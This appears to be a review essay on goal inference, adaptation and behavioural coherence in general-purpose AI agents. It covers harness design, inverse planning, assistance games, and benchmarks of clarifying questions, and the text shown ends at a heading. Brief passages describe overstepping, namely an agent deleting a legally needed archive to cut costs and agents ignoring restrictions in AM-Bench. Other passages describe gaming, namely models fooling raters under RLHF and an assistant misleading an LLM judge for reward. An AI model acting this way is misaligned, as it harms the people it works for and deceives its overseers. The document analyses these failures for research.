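# Goal inference and behavioural coherence over time as requirements for general-purpose AI agents

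## What a general-purpose agent has to do

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task by taking in information, choosing an action and using the result to choose the next one. Most agents in 2026 consist of a large language model, which produces text in response to text, and tools for searching the web, running programs, editing files or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent asked to fix a software fault reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and reads the error messages, repeating these steps until the tests pass or it gives up. An agent is general-purpose if its designers have not fixed in advance which tasks it will be given or where it will work.

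Such systems now complete long pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long humans take to complete the software tasks that an AI solves in half of its attempts (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). METR updated its figures in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), reported that the best models had reached tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

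### The loop, the model and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software around the model assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and passes the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model produces a message without requesting another tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the main result is often what those calls changed, such as rewritten files, rather than the closing message.

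The software around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the loop, tools, context management and guardrails among the harness's parts. The model on its own retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the earlier actions and results each time. The model's context window limits how much the harness can resend. This window is the largest amount of text, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter record and the agent continues from that. Engineers call this step compaction.

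Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the loop as two lines:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*ₜ)

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

At step *t*, the agent has a context *c*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ and receives an observation *o*ₜ. The rule *f* then produces the next context. The agent chooses each action using a policy, π, which in a language-model agent is a probability distribution over possible outputs. The policy depends only on the model's training and *c*ₜ. A commitment made in the first week of a project can therefore affect an action in the fifth only if some trace of it remains in the context or in a file that the agent reopens.

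The same model can perform better or worse as an agent depending on its harness. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Anthropic raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.3% to 61.6% by letting the model filter the output of its tools before that output reached the context window. Some parts of a harness also become unnecessary with newer models. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to finish its work too soon as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers built resets into the harness. Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) list separating the model's contribution from the harness's as one of the field's open measurement problems. They also distinguish the horizon of a task, meaning the number of dependent steps it takes, from the size of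 a model's context window. A harness that summarises well can let a model complete a very long task with a short context window, at some risk of losing a detail that matters later.

### Three requirements, and how each can fail alone

In a hypothetical case, the head of finance at a software company tells an agent to "cut our cloud bill" and leaves it to work for six weeks. The company rents computers and storage from a cloud provider, and the agent can read the invoices, start and stop machines, and move or delete data.

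*Goal inference* means working out what outcome someone wants when nobody has stated it in full. One of the larger storage charges is for an archive of old contracts and emails that no one has opened in four years. Deleting it would lower the bill, but the company keeps it because its lawyers may have to produce it in court. The head of finance did not mention the archive because no employee would have considered deleting it. An agent that deletes it has misread the aim, even if it understood the provider's prices perfectly and every action it took over the six weeks served the single goal of a smaller invoice.

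*Adaptation* means changing beliefs, plans or methods in response to new information from the environment while keeping the same goal. Suppose the agent leaves the archive alone and spends the first week moving work to a distant data centre where machines are cheap. In week three the provider raises its charge for sending data between centres. An agent that still relies on the old prices and moves more work every day will increase the bill. Its goal is right and its actions are consistent, but its world model, the representation it uses to predict the results of its actions, is wrong. Wang and colleagues advise treating all prior knowledge of an environment as a hypothesis and testing it with cheap trial actions before expensive ones, because documentation goes out of date and systems change without notice.

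*Behavioural coherence* is the degree to which actions at different times serve the same goal and respect earlier commitments. Suppose that in week one an agent managing a company's servers signs the company up for a year's use of a block of servers in return for a discount. In week five it finds a cheaper type of server and moves everything across, so the company pays for both while the reserved block stands idle. The agent understood the company's request and had up-to-date prices, and each decision looks sensible on its own. The cause may simply be that a compaction of the agent's context dropped the line about the year's commitment.

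Adaptation and incoherence can look identical from the outside. The difference is whether the agent had a reason to reverse course, either because circumstances changed or because the company changed what it wanted. If the provider had cancelled the discount in week four and released the company from its contract, leaving the reserved servers would have been right. Coherence in this sense means keeping to a goal and to the commitments that still serve it, so an agent can change its plan completely and remain coherent. Chen and colleagues' definition also allows for this, since it requires consistency with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan".

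A system that is too stable persists with a plan that no longer fits, and one that is too adaptive is diverted by every new piece of information. Wang and colleagues trace this tension to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication, and propose two loops running at different speeds. The fast loop keeps the current goal in place, for example by putting the original instruction back into the context at intervals. In the slow loop, the agent reconsiders how it has represented the goal, but only when trouble persists, and it may refer the question to a human. They argue for this design principle by analogy with classical control theory.

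The final invoice does not reliably show which requirement the agent failed. The deleted archive appears as a saving. The missed price change and the idle servers both leave the total higher than it should be, but so would a lack of skill, such as botching a transfer and having to run it twice. An evaluator has to look at the individual actions and at what the agent had reason to believe when it took them.

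### Where the requirements come from

All three follow from handing over a task without handing over a procedure. Researchers in AI governance, who study how institutions should oversee these systems, had described that kind of delegation before agents could do much of it. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line between agents and other software. They named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

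- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if built to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions about a distant future.

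Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes only the topic and returns the review, which saves the user work, but the user no longer chooses which papers to include.

In the cloud-bill case, these characteristics account for most of what the agent needs. Nobody has prescribed a method, so it has to find out how the provider's system works. Its actions take effect at once, so no colleague can catch a misreading before the archive is lost. And because its decisions are linked, a decision in week five can undo the work of week one. But Chan and colleagues use "underspecification" to mean that operators or designers provide the goal and the system works out how to achieve it. With the archive, the goal itself was incomplete.

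*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (causal effect on an environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a 2024 model, gets 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. The difference in generality matters for goal inference and adaptation. AlphaGo's designers knew the rules of Go and what counts as winning, so they could build the system around both, but a general-purpose agent encounters the rules and aim of each new task only when it is in use.

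Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for goal complexity rises from a single aim that the agent can pursue directly, through goals that it must break into ordered subgoals, to a top level at which it can also generate its own goals without bound and "interpret underspecified objectives". Putting those last two abilities on the same level is questionable, because ordinary requests are often underspecified. An agent told to "cut our cloud bill" doesn't need to be able to generate its own goals to see that it shouldn't delete the archive. The paper's closest match to coherence over time is one of the seven definitions of an agent that it compares. That definition, from Shavit and colleagues in 2023, requires actions that "consistently contribute towards achieving goals over an extended period of time".

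Some researchers have singled out coherence as the requirement that held agents back. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, cites John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as having speculated that coherence was the missing piece. Schulman's own answers in a May 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, were more guarded and touched on all three requirements. Patel suggested that models were already clever from one word to the next and mainly lacked the ability to keep working towards a larger goal for more than about five minutes. Schulman replied that better performance on long tasks "might go quite far" but would not "unlock all capabilities". He said that human experts might also have taste, or deal better with ambiguity. He later added that a task of many steps requires learning and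 memory that update during the task.

Events since then fit the guarded version. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks about five hours long half the time, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, could do the same with tasks of about twelve hours. By November the figure was a working week. Yet *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Task length is an imperfect measure of coherence, because longer tasks tend to demand more skill as well as more consistency. Still, agents have gone from tasks lasting minutes to tasks lasting days when the result can be checked, and have improved less on work in which someone must decide what a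 good result would be.

### Three sources of a goal

An agent can learn what goals it should pursue from a person's behaviour, a person's words, or the environment, and each source requires a different kind of inference.

People's behaviour is indirect evidence of what they want. If the company's lawyers renew the storage contract for the archive every year, somebody wants it kept, even if the instruction doesn't say so. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the main technique for inferring goals from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning. It uses observed behaviour to reconstruct a reward function, which represents numerically what the person seems to be trying to obtain. People's words are more direct evidence, but they are usually incomplete. The agent can fill the gaps from what it knows about companies and lawsuits, or it can ask. In Codex, as Bolin notes, the message that ends a cycle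 may be a question to the user.

An environment can also have its own success condition, as a game does whether or not anyone explains how to win. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover how to win them. Reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, usually works with goals of this type. Sutton and Barto's textbook, which Chan and colleagues quote, describes the environment as giving rise to rewards that the agent tries to maximise over time.

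Once a player finds a game's winning condition, there is nothing more to learn about the goal. A person's words and behaviour, however, can both mislead about what they intend. For example, engineers sometimes leave a machine running for years because they have forgotten it exists, rather than because they need it. The cloud-bill task makes these two situations easy to confuse because the invoice total looks like a score. An agent that treats the total as the winning condition will delete the archive and record a gain. Success at unfamiliar games is therefore weak evidence that an agent can tell what a client wants, and neither ability guarantees that it will still be pursuing the same goal in week five.

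## Inferring a goal from behaviour

Someone who sees a colleague carry an empty mug towards the kitchen will usually conclude that the colleague wants a drink. This assumes that the colleague is acting sensibly, since a person wandering at random might also end up in the kitchen. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models this reasoning computationally. Inverse planning reverses the usual process of choosing actions to reach a goal. It starts from the actions and infers which goal would have led a roughly rational person, with that person's beliefs about the world, to choose them. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), an earlier paper by the same researchers, used the idea to predict what a figure in a simple animated world would do when the constraints around it changed, which an observer who had only memorised the figure's past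 movements could not do.

In machine learning, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the closely related problem of recovering a reward function from optimal behaviour. Its two intended uses were learning a skill from an expert and finding out what a natural system is optimising. A reward function holds more information than a destination because it can represent trade-offs, such as how much extra walking a better coffee is worth. More than one reward function can make a given policy optimal, so Ng and Russell began by describing the whole set of them.

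### From a step to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, meaning how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing anything. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, meaning how probable the observed actions would be if the person had that goal. To calculate the likelihood, the observer needs a model of how people act on their goals. The most common one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

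P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The value of an action is what the person can expect to gain by taking it and acting well afterwards. The number β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very large β they almost always choose the best action.

Suppose a walker is heading for either a café or a library, and the observer thinks the two equally likely. At each junction the walker can step towards one or the other. For someone who wants the café, the step towards it is worth one unit more than the alternative, and for someone who wants the library it is worth one unit less. With β = 1, a walker who wants the café steps towards it with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 0.73, and a walker who wants the library steps towards the café with probability 0.27. Seeing one step towards the café therefore raises the observer's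 probability that the walker wants the café from 0.50 to 0.73. Each further step towards it multiplies the odds by *e*, so after three steps the odds are about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95.

In general, after *n* steps towards the café, the probability that it is the goal is 1/(1 + exp(−β*n*)). An observer who thinks the walker careless, with β = 0.1, would assign the café a probability of only 0.57 after three steps, whereas one who sets β at 3 would assign it 0.95 after one. The same path can therefore justify very different degrees of confidence, depending on how competent the observer thinks the walker is.

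### Predicting where simulated walkers are going

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tested goal inference on a larger problem of this kind in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. "Theory of mind", in psychology, means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The simulated environment has 24 destinations, four for each of six activities such as eating, studying and exercise. Each walker has fixed preferences among them and beliefs about which are open. All 24 destinations are open, but on most walks the walker wrongly believes that three to five are closed. The simulator picks an activity according to the walker's preferences, then a place the walker believes is open, and sends the walker there by a nearly shortest route.

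The researchers' structured model is a neural network that receives ten earlier walks by the same walker, five recent ones and the visible part of the current walk. It first estimates the walker's preferences and beliefs, then predicts the destination from those estimates and the current path, with no other access to the earlier walks. The researchers trained it on 2,040 walks by 15 walkers, using the true preferences and beliefs that the simulator had recorded. In testing, the network received only the walks.

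After a tenth of the path, the network's first choice of destination was right 14% of the time, against about 4% for a random guess. By the end it was right 56% of the time. Doering and colleagues compared it with several other predictors:

| Predictor | Half the path | 90% of the path | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Network, current path only | 28% | 51% | 44% |
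| Network, current path and earlier walks | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| The same, also trained on preferences and beliefs | 32% | 49% | 48% |
| Structured network | 36% | 59% | 56% |
| Bayesian inverse planning | 35% | 68% | 93% |

The networks mostly got slightly worse over the last tenth of the path because they average over every step, which dilutes the final one, where the walker arrives. Inverse planning avoids this problem. It combined the walker's past visits with the noisy-rationality formula and assumed nearly shortest routes, which was correct in this simulator. Once most of the path was visible, a correct model of how people act on their goals helped far more than training. At the halfway point, where the walker's habits still matter more than the route, the structured network was slightly ahead.

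The structured network did about as well on 480 walks by new walkers with freshly drawn preferences, scoring 12% after a tenth of the path, 36% halfway and 57% at the end. It still received ten earlier walks by each new walker. After a tenth of the path, ranking places by past visits alone did better, at 15%.

It is less clear that the structure itself improves accuracy. When Doering and colleagues repeated the training from five random starting points, the structured network averaged 20% accuracy, compared with 25% for a network with the same training but no structured bottleneck. A better-supported advantage is that researchers can edit the structured network's estimates and see what changes. When a walker was halfway along the path, replacing their estimated preferences with a preference for another activity raised the total probability of that activity's places by an average of 14 to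 34 percentage points. Marking the true destination as closed in the walker's beliefs lowered its probability by only about two points.

Beliefs were also harder to infer than preferences. The network classified 76% of them correctly. Assuming that every walker believed every place was open would have scored about 86%, but it would have missed every false belief. One reason for the difficulty is that false beliefs were rare. Another is that a walker who avoids a café may dislike it or think it is shut, and the path looks the same in both cases.

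Language models have mostly been tested differently, by reading a story and answering questions about what a character believes. Doering and colleagues' review of that work describes early reports of competitive scores, followed by studies in which models fell short of people or small changes to the stories caused failures. The studies date from 2022 to 2024, so they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Answering questions about a story is also a fairly different task from inferring a goal from a long record of actions.

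### What behaviour leaves open

In the café example, the observer knew β. But β might instead be −1, in which case the walker tends to pick the worse step, as someone holding a map upside down would. If β is −1, three steps towards the café give it a probability of only 0.05. A competent walker who wants the café and a backwards walker who wants the library both have a 0.73 probability of moving towards the café at each step, so an observer can't tell them apart however many steps they take. An observer who starts out 90% sure that the walker is competent will give the café a probability of 0.86 after three steps, and never more than 0.90 however long the walk continues.

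Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, as reversing β and the destination did for the walker. An observer who could predict what a person would do in every situation would therefore still not know what the person wanted.

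Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, or that the person wants to do precisely what they did and does it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a human is much more complicated than these. It would have to specify, for instance, how much seeing an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the change is smaller for wine.

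The same action can fit different goals, depending on what the agent believes. For example, in a hand of poker, Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning cards.

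People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals, and which ways of pursuing them, are reasonable. One such assumption is that β is positive, which few would dispute. Most of the practical difficulty is in less obvious cases, such as deciding whether someone who keeps putting off a pension contribution prefers to spend the money now or is making a mistake they would like help correcting.

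Some ambiguity remains even when the observer has the right model of behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly how much. If a person is noisily rational, their behaviour narrows the reward function down to a family whose members all rank every possible policy in the same order. Any member will therefore do for choosing actions in the same environment, but this is not guaranteed in a new one.

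Two goals can explain the same behaviour in one environment but lead to different behaviour in another. For example, a commuter usually takes a train that is late one day in ten, rather than a slower bus worth 0.5 to her every day. Arriving on time may be worth 1 to her and arriving late 0, so that the train is worth 0.9 on average. But the average would also be 0.9, and her choices the same, if arriving on time were worth 0 and arriving late 9. If the railway improves and the train is late only one day in a hundred, the train is worth 0.99 on the first account and she should keep taking it. On the second it is worth 0.09 and she should switch to the bus. With more extreme values, −99 for on time and 900 for late, a fall in lateness from 10% to 9% is enough to reverse the choice. Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen after any change in how the environment responds to actions, however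 small, and after a change in how heavily the person discounts the future.

Any model of a person's behaviour is wrong to some extent. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can still rank policies correctly with the wrong positive value of the rationality parameter β, but any other error can make the ranking wrong. If the observer only needs to know which policy is best, it is enough that the person takes the best action more often than any other and never rules an action out completely. Even a slight mistake about how the person discounts the future can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Most methods assume that people discount at a constant rate, but a large body of behavioural research suggests that they do not.

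These results are worst cases, and prior knowledge rules out many of them. Nobody would believe that the commuter enjoys being late, for example. Watching the same person in several environments also helps, because it can eliminate reward functions that fit only one. But it can't distinguish a competent person from someone who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for it, since both would behave identically everywhere. To tell them apart, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how the person reaches a decision. If Alice worked out the odds from the cards, she probably wanted the money.

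### Helping while the goal is still uncertain

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standards, without recovering the expert's reward function. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's speed and distance from other cars. A learner that matches the expert's average on every feature will therefore match the expert's score, whatever the weights are. This is enough for imitation, but an assistant has to do things that the person isn't doing, so it needs some idea of what the person is trying to achieve.

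An assistance game makes this uncertainty part of the task. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", two years after Fern and colleagues had proposed a similar one. Both players try to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *b*ₜ; θ) ]

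where *s*ₜ is the state of the environment at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the person's action, *b*ₜ is the assistant's, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The goal is θ. The person can see it, and the assistant has to infer it from the history of states and actions.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) contrasts assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training favours the highly rated ones, including those that fool the rater. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because the reward depends on θ and not on the person's opinion. The assistant also has a reason to find out more before doing anything risky. This argument holds inside the game, where θ exists and determines the reward, but anyone training a real assistant still has to supply something that determines the reward.

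Laidlaw and colleagues studied an assistant that helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The assistant has to infer the goal, a blueprint that only the person can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so placing a block that is right with probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, and the assistant should place it only if *p* is above one half. The assistant needs to know very little about the blueprint to help with some work, such as digging out the foundations, but a lot to help decorate the finished house.

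PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best-tuned version contributed only 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each position, and another predicts the person's next action. In training, the algorithm uses both predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and choose among them. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, does much the same using the known rules of its games.

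Training took far more practice than real people could provide, so the researchers needed a simulated person, and their choice of simulation tested the noisy-rationality assumption. A noisily rational builder predicted real people's actions badly and completed 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Assistants that trained with purely reward-driven builders did worst. The simulation that produced the best assistants combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people, and completed 26% in three minutes. Because those people were following known blueprints, the researchers could measure how goals led to actions instead of assuming it. Outside a game, researchers don't have such a record of people's goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns.

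With the final assistant's help, the simulated person needed 179 building actions per house, down from 245 alone. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper, as language models learn from example answers, reduced the number only to 241. Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people, each of whom built the same house alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others itself. The study is small, and it did not include an assistant trained on human feedback, a method the researchers found hard to adapt to a two-player game.

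They propose applying the same method to language models. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge's mistakes would affect the reward, so the assistant could increase its reward by misleading the judge, even if it gained nothing by misleading the user. But this assistant could ask the user what they wanted, whereas the Minecraft assistant could only move, place blocks and break them.

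## Inferring a goal from an incomplete instruction

Most instructions leave out far more than they include. A head of finance who says "cut our cloud bill" doesn't mention keeping the company's website running, obeying the law or leaving the payroll records alone. They could add all this, but the list would have no obvious end, and a competent employee would already know nearly everything on it.

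In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice published an influential account of how listeners fill such gaps. They assume the speaker is cooperating, which for Grice means following four maxims: give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what you have grounds to believe, be relevant, and be clear. Suppose a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The driver will assume the garage is open, because otherwise the remark would be irrelevant.

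An agent can interpret the cloud-bill request in the same way. By convention, cutting a bill means paying less for what you need, not going without it. The likely purpose is to save the company money, and losing a lawsuit would defeat that. The context includes the lawyers, who keep renewing the archive's storage contract. But the head of finance didn't mention the archive, perhaps because keeping it seemed too obvious to mention, or perhaps because they don't know it exists.

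### Combining words with actions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that uses a speaker's actions to help interpret their requests. Its method, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), extends inverse planning, which infers a goal from actions, by also using words as evidence. In one test environment, a player on a grid wants one of four coloured gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Keys open doors of their own colour, and the assistant can fetch keys and unlock doors. In one puzzle, the player takes a few steps and asks for a red key when there are three red keys.

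CLIPS relies on a model of how a player comes to make such a request:

1. The player, who is noisily rational, has a goal and works out a joint plan for reaching it, which covers the assistant's moves as well as their own.
2. The player carries out their own part of the plan.
3. At some point the player may put part of the plan into words. Long sentences take effort, so they mention only a few important steps, such as handing over a key.

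The assistant then applies Bayes' rule to both kinds of evidence:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

A language model supplies the last term by estimating how probable the player's sentence is as a way of expressing the planned steps.

Suppose the yellow, blue and green gems are equally likely at first to be the player's goal. A player who wants the yellow or blue gem would ask for a red key with probability 0.5, but one who wants the green gem, which needs no red key, would do so with probability 0.01. The player's steps are four times as probable if the goal is the yellow or green gem as if it is the blue one. Singling out yellow takes both kinds of evidence, because the request is equally probable for yellow and blue, and the steps are equally probable for yellow and green. Together they give yellow a probability of 0.79.

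Finally, the assistant picks the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each possible goal by its probability. Sometimes this lets it help without knowing which goal is right. In one puzzle, the player asked it to unlock a red door when there were two, and it chose the door that led to both the blue gem and the green gem. The assistant ignores its own past moves when it infers the goal. Otherwise, if it had stood still so far, it might conclude that the player wanted something that required no help.

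Over 30 puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. People who saw the same puzzles averaged 0.67. CLIPS also beat the alternatives in a simulated household. For example, it had to work out that someone who had laid three plates and then asked for the forks and knives needed three of each.

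These environments were small enough for Tan and colleagues to list every possible goal. One had four gems, and the other had at most a dozen household tasks. But an instruction like "cut our cloud bill" could mean too many things to list. CLIPS also cannot ask questions, which the researchers left to future work.

### Deciding whether to ask

Suppose the agent has narrowed the cloud-bill request down to two readings and thinks one of them 70% likely. Acting on the right reading is worth 10, acting on the wrong one costs 20, and asking costs 2. On average, acting straight away is worth

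0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the answer is certain to settle the matter, asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Acting without asking is better only when the agent is more than about 93% sure.

A question pays off only when the agent would otherwise have been wrong. If *p* is the agent's confidence, *D* is the difference in value between getting it right and getting it wrong, and *c* is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

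(1 − *p*) × *D* > *c*

Here *D* is 30 and *c* is 2, so asking is worthwhile if the chance of error is more than one in fifteen.

*D* is larger when the harm is irreversible. If deleting the archive were permanent and lost the company a lawsuit, *D* would be 1,000 instead of 20, and the agent would have to be 99.8% sure before acting without asking. If the provider kept deleted files for a month, *D* would be only 2, and 83% would be enough. The agent can sometimes reduce *D* itself, for instance by moving the archive to cheaper storage instead of deleting it.

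Asking too many questions can do more harm than good. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, point out that questions interrupt people, delay the work and, if there are too many, erode trust. In the cloud-bill example, asking five questions would cancel out the benefit of interpreting the instruction correctly. If the agent is 95% sure of a detail, asking about it is worthwhile only if *D* is above 40.

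The person asked may also not know the answer. If the head of finance can answer only half the time, asking when the agent is 70% confident is worth 3.5 instead of 8. That is still better than guessing, though the agent might do better to ask the lawyers.

All these calculations assume the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is right 70% of the time but is 95% confident will go ahead without asking, and average 1 instead of 8.

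### Removing details from tasks

Researchers test this judgement by removing details from tasks that agents can otherwise do and letting the agents ask for them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 reports of real software faults. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vague summary and played a user who had the full version. When required to ask questions, all six models fixed significantly more faults than they did from the summary alone, improving by up to 74%. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many faults as it did with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B fixed 54% as many.

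The models were worse at deciding when to ask. In a second experiment, they received either the full report or the summary and could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56% of the summaries and 8% of the full reports. When the prompt stressed that success depended on having every relevant detail, the figures were 82% and 3%. Under the same prompt, Llama asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

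Pu and colleagues built 285 incomplete tasks from three existing tests, usually by deleting one or two details. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to spot. They altered 300 programming and database tasks so that each had three to five gaps, which typically appear only once the agent has started work. One task is to count "quick" pit stops in a database of motor races, with no definition of "quick". The agent must resolve every gap to pass. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

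| Test and model | All details | Details removed | Removed, but agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, tool use: Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| The same: GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Pu and colleagues, programming: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| The same: GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | near 0% | 39% |
| The same: GPT-5.4 | 86% | near 0% | 17% |
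| Trinh and colleagues, programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | near 0% | 9% |
| The same: GPT-5.4 | 67% | near 0% | 1% |

The drops are partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. Trinh and colleagues kept only those that agents almost never passed without asking, and half of Pu and colleagues' tool-use tasks were ones that agents had failed in every trial run. Scores also fall steeply because the agent must resolve every gap. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in only 14% of attempts.

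In Pu and colleagues' programming tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in only 11% of attempts, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81%. Sonnet 4.5's low rate helps explain why being able to ask gained it nothing. In the tool-use tasks, both models gained 32 percentage points from asking, but GPT-5.2 needed far more questions to do so. Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions over 300 attempts when the prompt described the user as a busy executive, and 266 when it described someone sitting beside the agent and waiting to help. Asking raised its partial-credit score by 17 points with the executive and 26 with the helper.

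How well agents perform depends heavily on what kind of detail is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses on 48 tasks. With full instructions, agents completed the task in 77% of runs and nearly always kept to the restrictions. When the goal was missing, they completed the task in 14% of runs. When the restrictions were missing, they completed it in 78% of runs but kept to those restrictions in only 5%, and no run did both. An agent that deletes the archive fails in the same way, because the work looks finished.

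That result needs some caution, because Huang and colleagues put forbidden tools and data within the agents' reach and graded them on rules nobody had told them, which a human might have broken too. But the agents seldom asked questions. Averaged over all the incomplete versions, they asked in 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses and 27% in the fourth, and the choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model. Nobody answered these questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by replacing each run that included a question with the same agent's results on the full instructions. Estimated success rose from 13% to 37% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3% when the restrictions were missing.

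### Not noticing, guessing and ignoring the answer

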